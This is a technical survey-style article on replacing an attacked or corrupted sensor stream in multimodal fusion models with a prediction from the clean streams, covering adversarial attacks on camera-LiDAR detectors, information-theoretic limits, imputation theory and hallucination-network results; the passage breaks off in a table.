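# Reconstructing a corrupted input stream from the remaining clean modalities

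## What it means to replace one input with a prediction from the others

Many machine-learning systems take in more than one kind of input. A self-driving car combines cameras with laser scanners, a hospital system may combine several types of scan, and some chatbots accept pictures and sound along with text. Sensor failure, noise or tampering can corrupt one of these inputs. Because the inputs usually contain overlapping information about a scene, a model can learn to predict the corrupted input from the clean ones, and the system can use the prediction in its place.

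The idea has a large literature. *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 354 papers, the latest from August 2025, on systems that must cope when an input is missing. It lists broken sensors, hardware limits, privacy, interference and lost transmissions as causes, but not attackers, which is much of the reason this literature is difficult to read for security purposes.

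### A car with two sensors

A *modality* is a kind of input, such as images or sound, and a *stream* is the data of one modality as it reaches the model. A car might have a camera, which supplies colour images, and a LiDAR, which times the reflections of its laser pulses to produce a cloud of points in three dimensions. A *fusion model* combines the two streams to produce one output, here a set of boxes around nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It can join the streams at the start, after separate networks have turned each one into *features* (the internal numbers a network computes from its input), or at the end, when each sensor has produced its own list of objects. Most current driving models join features.

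*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on LiDAR, simulates the two main forms. In an injection attack, outside laser signals add points that look like a car where there is none. In a removal attack, the returns from a real car disappear. The removal simulations, which follow earlier hardware measurements, delete 90 to 100% of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide. In both attacks, the LiDAR is the *untrusted stream* and the camera is the *clean stream*. "Clean" only means that the defender assumes the stream is intact, though an attacker could also corrupt the camera.

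### What one bad stream does to a fusion model

A detector that combines camera and LiDAR data can be fooled through one sensor even when the other is clean. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Sensor Adversarial Traits* by changing only the image given to a well-performing open-source detector. For some years, people had treated extra sensors as a defence in themselves, reasonably hoping that a clean sensor would outvote a corrupted one.

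The broader early test came from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. They worked with an *adversarial perturbation*, a change to the input that an attacker picks in order to cause an error. For a model $f$ with streams $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and correct answer $y$, the attacker who controls stream $i$ looks for

$$\delta^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i + \delta,\, x_{-i}),\, y\big),$$

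where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the output is and $x_{-i}$ stands for all the other streams, which stay as they were. The number $\epsilon$ is the *budget*, the largest change allowed. A result under attack means little without it.

On KITTI, a driving dataset, Yang and colleagues gave their model a colour image, a depth map from the LiDAR and a second depth map computed from a pair of cameras. With clean inputs, it detected cars at an average precision of 93.5 out of 100. When an attacker could shift each value of the LiDAR map by up to 16 steps out of 256, that fell to 1.58. A model trained on only the other two streams scored 93.2, so the fusion model failed even though its intact inputs held nearly everything the task required.

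Every reconstruction has to be compared with the *clean-streams-only baseline*, a model that ignores the corrupted stream. The gap between this baseline and the full model differs a lot by task. In a test of recognising kitchen actions from video, motion and sound, attacking any one stream cut the undefended model's accuracy from 30.2% to zero, while the baseline without video reached 21.9%. In a test of judging the sentiment of film reviews, replacing one word per sentence cut two-way accuracy from 79.8% to 39.5%, worse than guessing, while a model that ignored the text scored 69.8%.

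*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, partly because it makes a different comparison. Wang and colleagues built camera-only, LiDAR-only and combined versions of the same detector. The combined versions usually did better, both on clean data (a mean average precision of 0.361 and 0.350, against 0.322 for the camera and 0.238 for the LiDAR) and when an attacker perturbed one sensor. But they compared fusion models with single-sensor models under the same attack, whereas the 93.2 above comes from a model that never sees the attacked stream. The comparison with an unattacked model is the relevant one for a defender who can switch off the attacked sensor.

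Yang and colleagues made the first comparison too, but found that fusion hardly helped on their harder tasks. Two differences in set-up probably explain much of this disagreement. Yang and colleagues used models that fuse in the middle or late, and Wang and colleagues found that late fusion is much less resistant than early fusion to attacks on the whole image. Attack budgets matter too, since Wang and colleagues' models all did badly under very strong whole-image attacks. Fusion seems to give some resistance at small budgets but to be unreliable at large ones.

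Later work has mostly supported the pessimistic view. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera, the less important sensor for this task, using patches that an attacker could print and place in the scene. Patches fixed to a target object worked against all six. Against the two models that were sensitive to changes anywhere in the image, a patch on the background cut mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) still list fragile fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

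Streams also differ in how much harm they can do. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, perturbed one modality at a time in a model that reads video, text and audio. To make the attacks comparable they changed the features instead of the raw inputs, and set each budget to the same fraction $\lambda$ of the size of the features. The damage was clearly unequal, and in their sentiment task video was the weakest point. A first-order approximation explains why. The increase in the model's error from perturbing modality $m$ is roughly

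$$\lambda \cdot \|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\| \cdot \|x_m\|,$$

the sensitivity of the error to that modality's features times the size of those features, and neither quantity has any reason to match across modalities. Equal budgets in feature space are not equal costs in the world, though. A LiDAR attacker needs lasers and timing equipment, and a camera attacker may need only a printer.

### Decide, predict, feed

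If the camera alone is nearly enough and the attacked LiDAR makes the results worse, an obvious response is to discard the LiDAR data. But the fusion model is built for two streams and may perform badly with one. The simplest fix is to replace the missing stream with a *placeholder*, a fixed value such as zeros or an average. Filling in a missing stream with any value, constant or predicted, is called *imputation*. The more ambitious version, which predicts the missing stream from the others, has three steps.

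First, a rule called the *switch* is needed to determine that the LiDAR is untrusted. Yang and colleagues trained an "odd-one-out network" for this. It takes the features of all $k$ streams and outputs $k+1$ probabilities, one for each stream being the odd one and one for everything being fine. On KITTI it was right for 93.5 to 98.2% of attacked inputs and 96.2% of clean ones, where guessing would give 25%. On the kitchen videos, whose streams share less information, it classified only 66.8% of clean inputs as clean. The switch can therefore let an attack through or discard a good stream.

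Their system used the switch to leave out the suspect stream without predicting a replacement, which raised car detection under LiDAR attack from 1.58 back up to 87.8. The switch was trained with three streams, and the experiments cover only models with at least three. This is a serious restriction for a car with two sensors. When a camera and a LiDAR disagree, the system cannot identify the corrupted one from the disagreement alone, so the switch needs some other evidence.

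Second, a model predicts the LiDAR stream, or its features, from the camera. This model is the *reconstructor*, and its output is the *reconstructed stream*. Third, the system feeds that output to the fusion model in the LiDAR's place. With $x_C$ for the camera stream, $r$ for the reconstructor and $f$ for the fusion model, the car now acts on

$$f\big(x_C,\, r(x_C)\big).$$

This expression does not include the LiDAR input, so the whole system depends only on the camera image. The reconstructor can therefore only re-express information the camera already captured, and the fair baseline is a detector trained on camera images alone.

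The defender could instead harden the fusion model by *adversarial training*, which means training on attacked examples. When Wang and colleagues trained their early-fusion detector on image attacks, its score on clean data fell from 0.361 to 0.200, and it also became weaker against attacks on the LiDAR. Training on attacks against both sensors at once did better, but the gain in robustness was small.

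### Where the prediction happens

A reconstructor can work on raw data. *Low to High Dimensional Modality Hallucination using Aggregated Fields of View* (2020) gives an example from robotics-style vision, in which the system has lost its colour camera and a network generates a colour image from the depth image. Using both images gave better results than using depth alone. Working on raw data leaves the fusion model unchanged, and a person can look at the output and see whether it makes sense. But it takes a lot of computation, because the generator has to produce every pixel or point, including those irrelevant to the task. Wu and colleagues note that storage and computation grow with the number of modalities, and that good generators are hard to train when one modality is scarce in the data.

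The second level predicts features instead of pixels. A *hallucination network* takes one modality as input and learns to imitate the features that another network computes from a different modality. In the original version, which Wu and colleagues trace to Hoffman and others in 2016, the network takes colour images, and training penalises the squared distance between its features and those of a network that takes depth images. *Learning with privileged information via adversarial discriminative modality distillation* (2018) gives the aim as recovering the depth features that help with the task, not estimating a true depth map. A colour network and a depth network first learn the task separately, and the hallucination network then learns to produce features that are hard to distinguish from the depth network's. ("Adversarial" here refers to a contest between two networks during training,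 not to an attacker.) At test time, the colour and hallucination networks run in parallel, both on colour input. Feature predictors are smaller than image generators, and easier to train and to fit into an existing model.

The third level matches only outputs. A teacher network that sees the missing modality, or all modalities, produces predictions, and a student that sees only the clean streams learns to reproduce them. Both this and the hallucination network are forms of *cross-modal distillation*, which trains a network on one modality to match the features or outputs of a network that sees another. Output matching doesn't reconstruct a stream, though, so the third step of the defence no longer applies. The student is a clean-streams-only model with better training than usual. It probably also needs the least computation of the three at test time, since only one network has to run.

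All three normally need paired data during training, meaning many intact recordings in which both sensors captured the same moment. Wu and colleagues found that most distillation methods cannot train on datasets in which some samples lack a modality, though some methods that match intermediate features or use self-distillation can. Feature methods that learn by rebuilding the missing input have the same limitation.

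### Four tests that papers run together

"Robust to a corrupted sensor" can describe four quite different experiments.

| Test | Untrusted stream | Clean streams | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream absent | never arrives, and the system knows it | intact | the prediction is useful |
| Random noise | damaged, with no aim at the model | intact | the system copes with ordinary faults |
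| Attack on the replaced stream | changed by an attacker within a budget | intact | the switch and the replacement hold up |
| Attack on the stream used for prediction | intact or not | at least one changed by an attacker | the reconstructor holds up |

The absent-stream test is the easiest to run and the most favourable to the system, because the system knows exactly which stream to ignore. The lost colour camera above is an example. Random noise is a harder test, but it samples typical damage, whereas an attacker searches for the worst case. For a long time it was the usual test for fusion models. Yang and colleagues observed that earlier experiments on single-stream robustness had used only corruptions such as blurring and dropped data. This lasted longer in LiDAR research. Zhang and colleagues built ATLAS because the existing robustness benchmarks covered weather, sensor noise and lost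 beams but largely omitted deliberate attacks.

The word "attack" makes matters worse. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, report that camera "attacks" hurt five fusion models far more than radar attacks do. The eight camera attacks are three ordinary blurs, four motion blurs and a lens distortion. Earlier work showed that an attacker can cause some of these, for example by shaking a camera's stabiliser with sound waves, but nobody optimised them against the models. The difference between the camera and radar results is useful to know, but as evidence it is closer to the random-noise row than to the third row.

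In the third test, if the car always discards the LiDAR and the reconstructor reads only the camera, nothing the attacker does to the LiDAR can reach the output, so the score under attack must equal the score with the stream absent. Attacking the replaced stream adds information only where some of that stream still gets through, either because the switch fails to fire or because the reconstructor also reads the parts that look undamaged. A competent attacker would aim for these weaknesses, so it is important to test with an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at the whole system, including the switch. Yang and colleagues computed their perturbations this way, against the defended model. An attack computed against the undefended fusion model and then replayed on the defended one is a much weaker test.

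In the fourth test, the attacker perturbs the camera and either leaves the LiDAR alone or attacks it just enough to trigger the switch. The camera perturbation enters the fusion model twice, once directly and once through the prediction. Both copies come from the same altered image, so they may well agree, in which case a switch based on disagreement would detect little.

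## How much a predicted input can add

A car that replaces its LiDAR with a prediction from the camera is acting on the camera alone, which puts an exact limit on what the prediction can add. The limit is easiest to state with *mutual information*, $I(Y; X)$, the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Let $Y$ be the right answer (say, whether a pedestrian is ahead), $X_1$ the clean stream, $X_2$ the untrusted stream, and $g(X_1)$ the reconstruction of $X_2$.

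### The ceiling

The chain rule for mutual information splits the information in the pair $X_1, g(X_1)$ into two terms:

$$I(Y;\, X_1, g(X_1)) = I(Y; X_1) + I(Y;\, g(X_1) \mid X_1).$$

The second term is what $g(X_1)$ adds for someone who already has $X_1$. But anyone who has $X_1$ can compute $g(X_1)$, so there is nothing left to learn from it and the term is zero:

$$I(Y;\, X_1, g(X_1)) = I(Y; X_1).$$

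The same limit applies to a reconstructor that draws random samples, as many image generators do, as long as its random numbers are unrelated to $Y$. Accuracy is also limited, because any rule that takes $X_1$ and $g(X_1)$ is a function of $X_1$ and can't be more accurate than the best such function. A bigger reconstructor or a more realistic output doesn't raise the limit. The system can exceed it only by using data from $X_2$ itself, such as the part of a LiDAR scan that looks undamaged.

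The same chain rule, applied to the two real streams, shows that losing $X_2$ removes $I(Y; X_2 \mid X_1)$, the information about $Y$ that only $X_2$ carried. Judging by the baselines, this loss was close to zero in Yang and colleagues' car detection and substantial in their kitchen videos. For the kitchen videos, a video stream predicted from motion and sound could improve on the baseline without video only to the extent that the baseline had not used all the information in its own inputs.

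That exception matters, because trained models rarely use everything in their inputs. The limit concerns the information present in $X_1$, and a reconstructor can still help a system extract it. The reconstructor will have learned from many recordings in which both sensors worked, which need no human labels because the LiDAR scan is itself the target. A camera-only detector normally learns from labelled scenes, which are expensive. The hope behind hallucination networks is that a network learns better what to look for in an image by predicting the missing modality. Any such gain is over an imperfectly trained baseline, though, and should shrink as the baseline gets more data or better training.

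The other benefit is more mundane: a prediction gives a two-stream fusion model an input it can handle.

### Two readings of a coin

Suppose $Y$ is a fair coin flip, and two readings $X_1$ and $X_2$ match it 80% and 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the readings disagree, $X_2$ is right 69% of the time, so the best rule is always to follow $X_2$. The fusion model uses this rule and is fixed before any attack.

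| What the fusion rule receives as $X_2$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The real reading | 90% |
| The reading after an attacker flips it | 10% |
| A random placeholder | 50% |
| A prediction from $X_1$ | 80% |
| (Best possible rule using $X_1$ alone) | 80% |

The best prediction of $X_2$ from $X_1$ is a copy of $X_1$, so the rule that follows $X_2$ ends up following $X_1$ and reaches the ceiling exactly. $X_1$ carries 0.28 bits about the coin, and the two real readings together carry 0.64. No reconstructor can recover the 0.36-bit difference from $X_1$.

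The prediction matches the real $X_2$ only 74% of the time, which is fairly poor, but a better reconstruction would not improve the final answer. Using the prediction is 70 points better than using the attacked reading, 30 points better than using a random placeholder, and no better than using the clean streams alone. All three comparisons are accurate, but only the one with the clean streams alone shows whether the reconstructor was worth building.

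### What the switch costs

The table assumes that the system knows when $X_2$ is bad. In practice a switch has to decide. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 5% of clean inputs and catches 90% of attacks, and that the system uses the prediction whenever it fires. If the false alarms are unrelated to whether the readings are right, then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = 0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 89.5\%,$$
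$$\text{accuracy under attack} = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 73\%.$$

Without the switch the figures are 90% and 10%. The switch costs half a point on each clean input and gains 63 points on each attacked one, so if a fraction $p$ of inputs are attacked, it raises average accuracy only when

$$0.63\,p > 0.005\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.79\%.$$

When fewer than about one in 127 inputs is attacked, the defended system does worse on average than the undefended one. False alarms raise this threshold. Yang and colleagues' switch failed to recognise a third of clean kitchen videos as clean, and at that rate the coin's threshold rises to about 5% of inputs.

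A 5% false-alarm rate is also hard to get from two streams alone, because the two readings of the coin disagree 26% of the time when nothing is wrong. If a switch discards $X_2$ whenever it disagrees with $X_1$, the output always equals $X_1$. Accuracy is then 80% both under attack and on clean inputs, so the second sensor adds none.

Average accuracy is the wrong measure if an attacker picks the moment. The 0.79% threshold is for attacks that arrive at a fixed rate, like random faults, whatever is happening on the road, but an attacker can wait until a pedestrian steps out. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about one input in 12,600. The attack rate also depends on the defence. If an operator sees few attacks and removes the switch, each future attack does much more damage, which makes attacking more attractive.

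It seems better to report accuracy under attack separately from the drop in accuracy on clean inputs. Even the 73% is probably optimistic, since it averages over attacks that the switch detects and attacks that it misses. An attacker who can work out which attacks it misses will use only those, and accuracy will fall back to 10%.

### When a crude filler is enough

The random placeholder did badly partly because the fusion rule was fixed. Suppose the system instead replaces $X_2$ with a "missing" mark, and the designer retrains the rule on examples that include the mark. The rule learns to follow $X_1$ whenever the mark is present and gets 80% without a reconstructor.

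Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* In their setting, the answer is a function of several numerical inputs plus noise, and some inputs are missing. An imputation function fills each gap with a value computed from the observed inputs or with a constant. A learner is *universally consistent* if, for any data distribution, its error approaches the lowest possible level as the training set grows without bound. For almost all smooth imputation functions, a universally consistent learner trained on the filled-in data reaches the lowest error achievable from the incomplete data. This is true whatever causes the gaps, even when the hidden value itself determines whether it goes missing. ("Almost all" has a technical meaning that excludes certain coincidences.) A similar result holds for two-way classification.

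The proof is geometric. With three inputs, complete data points fill a three-dimensional space. After imputation, points with one missing input lie on a two-dimensional surface, with a different surface for each missing input. Two of these surfaces usually cross only along a line, so a flexible enough learner can almost always determine from a point's position which input was missing and apply a different rule on each surface.

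The theorem's condition on the learner matters for the defence because it excludes a fusion model that was trained only on intact streams and then given a placeholder. Such a model never saw the filled-in data. The theorem also doesn't cover realistic amounts of data. Even if the imputation is as accurate as possible, the rule the learner has to find may jump abruptly between surfaces, and such jumps are hard to learn.

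Le Morvan and colleagues also showed that two ideal components can fail when chained together, which is bad news for anyone hoping to attach a good reconstructor to an unchanged fusion model. Suppose the right answer is $X_2^2$ and, given $X_1$, the missing $X_2$ is equally likely to be $-1$ or $+1$. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 0. The rule that is perfect on intact data then outputs 0, when the right answer is always 1. In general the gap is governed by terms of the form

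$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\,\Sigma),$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the rule curves in the missing inputs and $\Sigma$ is the uncertainty that remains about them given the observed ones. The chain works well if the prediction is precise or the rule is nearly straight. Otherwise it is better to train the two parts together, which gave the best results in their simulations.

In *Imputation for Prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) tested how much imputation quality matters with ordinary amounts of data, running about a million experiments on 19 tables of real data. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values at random, filled the gaps with one of four methods ranging from the column average to a random forest, and trained one of three predictors on the result. They scored both the imputation and the prediction by $R^2$, the share of variation explained, where 1 is perfect.

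Better imputation usually went with better prediction, but the effect was small. An improvement of 0.1 in imputation $R^2$ typically raised prediction $R^2$ by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, the strongest predictor, going from the worst imputation method to the best increased imputation $R^2$ by about 0.3 and prediction $R^2$ by roughly 0.0075. The effect shrank further when the predictor also received a flag marking which values were filled in. The flag helped even though the deletions were random and so carried no information about the value being predicted. One proposed explanation is that the flag makes the abrupt jumps easier to learn. The equivalent for a sensor system is to pass the switch's decision to the fusion model along with the reconstructed stream.

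I would not apply the 10% figure to cameras and LiDAR, though, because it comes from tables that were missing single values and still had many other columns, which is a different problem from losing a whole stream. Losing a stream may be easier in one respect, since a system with three streams has at most eight patterns of missing streams, while a table with 20 columns has over a million patterns of missing values. The 10% figure also comes from random deletion, which favours imputation. When larger values were more likely to go missing, better imputation helped less, and without the flag it slightly hurt two of the three predictors.

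### Fusion models that lose to a single stream

The theorem does not establish how badly an unadapted fusion model performs when a whole stream is missing. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured this for models that take text and images. They trained nine architectures on each of three tasks: spotting hateful memes, classifying X-rays with their reports, and judging whether a sentence fits a picture. Then they removed the image and compared each model with a matching one trained only on text. The text-only model scored higher in all 27 settings, by an average of 3.3 points of F1 (a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms). The gap was under one point in eleven settings, often within the variation between training runs, and the largest gap was 15.5 points.

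The results for one architecture, in which the text and image parts attend to each other, show why the choice of baseline matters. The repairs tested include SMIL, a 2021 method that reconstructs the missing features, and Sui and colleagues' own method, which rotates the weights of a single layer towards those of the text-only model.

| Model and input | Hateful memes | X-rays | Sentence and picture |
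|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion model, text and image | 68.8 | 84.6 | 86.6 |
| Text-only model | 68.4 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| Fusion model, placeholder for image | 57.6 | 80.0 | 66.4 |
| Fusion model, image features reconstructed | 56.6 | 79.2 | 72.2 |
| Fusion model, one layer edited | 60.9 | 81.4 | 74.4 |

On the sentence task, reconstruction scored nearly six points above the placeholder but almost ten below the text-only model. On the other two tasks it did slightly worse than the placeholder. Sui and colleagues' own method beat the placeholder on all three tasks but scored below the text-only model on two of them. They ran SMIL mostly with its default settings and note that it was designed for cases where only some samples lack a modality, so a better-tuned version might narrow the gap.

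The most effective repair tried was retraining the fusion model from scratch on both complete inputs and inputs without the image. On the sentence task, this raised its text-only score from 66.4 to 79.9, within two points of the model trained only on text, and lowered its score on complete inputs by about one point. This fits the theorem, which suggests that a simple filler is mostly enough if the predictor is trained on it.

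These tasks may favor text unusually strongly. A model that scores 82 on whether a sentence fits a picture, without seeing the picture, is probably exploiting quirks of the wording, a problem Sui and colleagues acknowledge. But they found the same ordering in a multiple-choice task about images, where the full model scored 50.8%, the text-only model 47.2% and the fusion model without its image 38.9%. The fusion model did about as badly with the wrong image (39.9%). When they removed the text instead, on the three original tasks, an image-only model beat the fusion model. All of these results come from the absent-stream test.

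### A simple baseline against nineteen methods

A more sophisticated fusion model might cope better. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) reimplements 19 published methods and tests them on nine datasets, mostly medical data and video of people speaking, with up to 23 modalities and 488,131 samples. Its simple baseline has one encoder per modality and a transformer that combines their outputs. The transformer skips any missing modality, so it needs no placeholder or prediction. Every method uses the same encoders and data splits, and all are tuned.

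No method had more than about a 30% chance of beating the simple baseline by over one percentage point. The best single modality also did about as well as the baseline, with an estimated 41% chance of being more than a point better and a 53% chance of being more than a point worse. Rheude and colleagues think many reported gains came from uneven experiments. None of the papers they surveyed met their standard for hyperparameter tuning or reported statistical significance. One method's lead disappeared once they stopped the same speakers from appearing in both training and test data.

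Their evidence on missing modalities is more limited. They compared the simple baseline with three methods that infer missing information from the other modalities, using one hospital dataset of laboratory values, X-rays and heart recordings. All four performed similarly at every missing rate, but the best scored only 0.66 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, which leaves little room for a good reconstructor to stand out. Training time differed more. One of the three, which uses a diffusion model, took 203 seconds per training pass, against 15 for the baseline.

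Rheude and colleagues started their tuning from settings that suited the baseline, which may have disadvantaged the others. They also left out pretraining and distillation, the techniques most likely to give a reconstructor knowledge that a plain baseline lacks.

### Proxy tokens and the choice of baseline

*Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (Reza, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for prediction. The method starts from two large pretrained transformers, one per modality. Each processes its input as a list of vectors called tokens, one of which, the class token, summarises the whole input. The method adds a proxy token to each transformer and trains it to approximate the class token of the *other* modality. When the sound is missing, the video transformer's proxy token replaces the summary of the sound. The system adds the two summaries, and a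 single linear layer makes the decision. Training penalises the squared distance between each proxy and its target, and randomly drops one modality so that the classifier learns to work with proxies. Nearly all of the pretrained weights stay frozen.

The claimed gains are large. On a dataset for recognising actions from video and sound, the model scored 85.8% with the sound missing, against 51.0% for the best competitor. On a dataset of emotional speech, it scored 76.2% against 64.9%. On a food dataset with the text missing, it scored 75.7% against 69.6%, but with the images missing it was about a point behind.

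Those competitors were much smaller. The best of them has about 22 million parameters on the video and sound tasks, while the proxy-token model has 172 million, taken from encoders pretrained on large collections of images and sound. On the action dataset, the proxy-token model was already 20 points ahead with both streams present, when the proxies do nothing. A competitor of similar size matched it there (91.4% against 91.2%), but Reza and colleagues don't report how that competitor performs with a stream missing.

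Their comparisons with versions of their own model are more informative. With text missing on the food dataset, the full method beat a version trained only with random dropping of modalities by 12.0 points. Keeping the extra token but removing the penalty that makes it match the other modality lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. If the two experiments are comparable, around four fifths of the gain came from having a spare trainable token and about a fifth from predicting the missing stream. Across the four missing-stream cases they checked, removing the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.5 points.

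The proxy can also fail badly. When Reza and colleagues switched to an image encoder that lacks a class token, the action score with sound missing fell from 85.8% to 30.8%, even though the score with both streams was still 89.4%. They suggest that this encoder's summary discards details needed to infer sound. That may be right, but a classifier trained on the video alone doesn't have to infer sound, and I would guess it would have scored far above 31%.

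These papers disagree less than they appear to, because they use different baselines. Reza and colleagues compare their method with other fusion models that have lost a stream. Sui and colleagues' results indicate that such models are often worse than a model that never had the stream, sometimes by more than ten points, so a method can improve on them greatly and still only match a model that uses the clean streams alone. Rheude and colleagues compare against strong simple models and find little gain. The experiment missing for proxy tokens would be easy to run. It would train and test the same pretrained video encoder, with the same small adjustments, on video alone.

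## Depth features predicted from colour video

Several groups have compared an older reconstructor, the hallucination network, with a network that uses only the clean stream, a comparison that is missing for proxy tokens. Some have also run a stricter test against two clean-stream networks working together. The systems tested usually receive colour images as the clean stream and depth images, in which each pixel records a distance, as the untrusted one.

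### A third network

Labelled depth images are much scarcer than labelled colour images. In *Cross Modal Distillation for Supervision Transfer*, Gupta, Hoffman and Malik (2015) therefore trained a network on depth images to reproduce the features that a network trained on labelled colour images computed from the matching colour images. The depth images needed no labels.

A year later, Hoffman, Gupta and Darrell (2016), in *Learning With Side Information Through Modality Hallucination*, reversed the direction with the original hallucination network, whose teacher was the depth network. Their task was to detect beds, chairs, lamps and other household objects in indoor scenes. The hallucination network imitates the depth network at one middle layer, by minimising the feature-matching loss

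$$L_{\text{hall}} = \big\|\sigma(A_{\text{depth}}) - \sigma(A_{\text{hall}})\big\|_2^2,$$

where $A$ stands for the activations of that layer and $\sigma$ squeezes each one into the range from 0 to 1. At test time the system averages the scores of the colour and hallucination networks.

Hoffman and colleagues found that matching features after the last convolutional layer raised mean average precision on their validation images from 20.6 for colour alone to 24.2. Matching one layer later gave 20.4, no better than colour alone. The imitation was still rough after training, which cut the feature-matching loss on test images from 216.8 to 94.6, or 44% of its starting value.

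Training was the awkward part because it minimised eleven losses at once: five for object categories, five for box positions, and one for feature matching. Hoffman and colleagues weighted them by a rule of thumb that feature matching should contribute about ten times as much as any other term.

### Four training steps

Garcia, Morerio and Murino (2018), in *Modality Distillation with Multiple Stream Networks for Action Recognition*, split the training into stages to avoid this balancing. Their task was to recognise what a person is doing from five frames of a short video.

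1. A colour network and a depth network learn the task separately.
2. The two networks train together as a fusion model. At four layers, connections multiply the depth network's features into the colour network's features, element by element. This model sees both real streams, so Garcia and colleagues treat its accuracy as the upper bound for the final system.
3. The depth network's weights freeze, and a copy of them becomes the starting point of the hallucination network. The hallucination network takes colour video and learns to imitate the frozen depth network.
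4. The depth network drops out. The colour and hallucination networks train together on colour video and ordinary labels, with the predicted depth features now multiplying the colour features.

The idea behind the multiplication is that depth shows where in the frame the action is happening. For this to work, the colour and depth frames must line up, but a depth camera rarely has the same position and picture format as a colour camera. Garcia and colleagues aligned the frames using the positions of the person's joints, which came with the dataset.

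Step 3 combines the feature-matching loss with a distillation loss. If $z$ is the list of raw scores that the teacher gives to the possible actions, its softened prediction is

$$s = \mathrm{softmax}(z / T),$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*. Suppose that the teacher gives three actions the scores 10, 5 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and almost zero, which is hardly different from a plain label. At $T=10$ they are 51%, 31% and 19%, and the student can learn that the teacher finds the second action more similar to the first than the third is. With $y$ for the true label, $p$ for the student's prediction and $\ell$ for the cross-entropy (the standard penalty for a wrong probability), the distillation loss is

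$$L_{\text{GD}} = (1-\lambda)\,\ell(y, p) + \lambda\,\ell(s, p),$$

and the full loss is the weighted sum

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{GD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{hall}}.$$

Garcia and colleagues used a small validation set to choose $\alpha = \lambda = 0.5$ and $T = 10$. Half of the weight therefore goes to matching features, a quarter to the true labels and a quarter to the teacher's softened predictions.

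### Results on sixty actions

NTU RGB+D is a set of 56,880 videos in which 40 people perform 60 actions, such as brushing their teeth or hugging someone. The cross-subject split tests on people who don't appear in the training videos, and the cross-view split tests on camera positions that don't appear there. Garcia and colleagues reported these accuracies, in per cent:

| System and its input at test time | Cross-subject | Cross-view |
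|---|---|---|
| Colour network | 66.52 | 71.39 |
| Depth network | 70.44 | 75.16 |
| Fusion model, colour and real depth | 79.73 | 81.43 |
| 2016 method, colour only | 64.64 | – |
| Predicted depth after step 3, colour only | 71.93 | 74.10 |
| Predicted depth after step 4, colour only | 73.42 | 77.21 |

Predicted depth closed a little over half of the gap between colour alone and colour with real depth on both splits.

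The 2016 method, which Garcia and colleagues reimplemented for video, scored almost two points below the colour network. The low score seems to come more from how the method was trained than from the idea behind it. Switching to the full loss $L$ within the 2016 procedure raised the score to 70.70%, and training in stages with the 2016 loss raised it to 69.93%. Both changes together gave 71.10%, so they seem to fix much the same weakness. The multiplying connections added less than a point in step 3.

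Joint training with real depth also weakened the colour half of the fusion model on the cross-view split. By itself it scored 56.26%, 15 points below the same network before joint training. Its score on the cross-subject split did not drop. The drop on the cross-view split looks like the problem that Sui and colleagues measured for text and images, and is a reason to compare a reconstructor with a separately trained colour network.

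The cross-view gain is uncertain. *Learning with privileged information via adversarial discriminative modality distillation*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, lists the 2018 colour network at 80.01% on the cross-view split, not 71.39%, without explaining the change. The cross-subject figure is 66.52% in both papers. The follow-up's new colour network also scores exactly 80.01%, so the entry could be a copying error, but the text describes the two colour networks as equally good. If 80.01% is right, the 2018 system scored 2.8 points lower than the colour network alone on this split.

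The follow-up's own method replaces the distance between features with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish predicted features from real ones. The method scored 5.2 points higher than colour alone on the cross-subject split (73.11% against 67.95%) but only 1.5 points higher on the cross-view split (81.50% against 80.01%). Real depth would have added 9.8 and 5.5 points, respectively.

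Predicting colour features from depth worked badly. When Garcia and colleagues treated colour as the missing stream, cross-subject accuracy was 66.86%, lower than the 70.44% from depth alone. *Low to High Dimensional Modality Hallucination using Aggregated Fields of View* does report gains in this direction, but on other tasks and by generating whole images. So even if a hallucination network can replace a failed depth camera, one trained to replace a failed colour camera may not work.

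### One colour network or two

Predicted depth is computed from the colour video and adds no information to it, so any gain over colour alone must come from better use of the same pixels. Ensembling can explain some of the gain, because the system with predicted depth runs two networks and the baseline runs one. Two networks that start from different random weights make partly different mistakes, and averaging their scores cancels some of them. A fair baseline would therefore use two colour networks.

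Hoffman and colleagues ran that control in 2016, and the follow-up used it for classifying cropped images of indoor objects. Kampffmeyer, Salberg and Jenssen (2017), in *Urban Land Cover Classification with Missing Data Modalities*, ran it on aerial photographs of Vaihingen and Potsdam in Germany. Their task is to label each pixel as building, tree, car and so on, and the missing stream is a height map. Scores in the first row are mean average precision, and the others are accuracy in per cent.

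| Task and method | One colour network | Two colour networks | Colour and predicted depth | Colour and real depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
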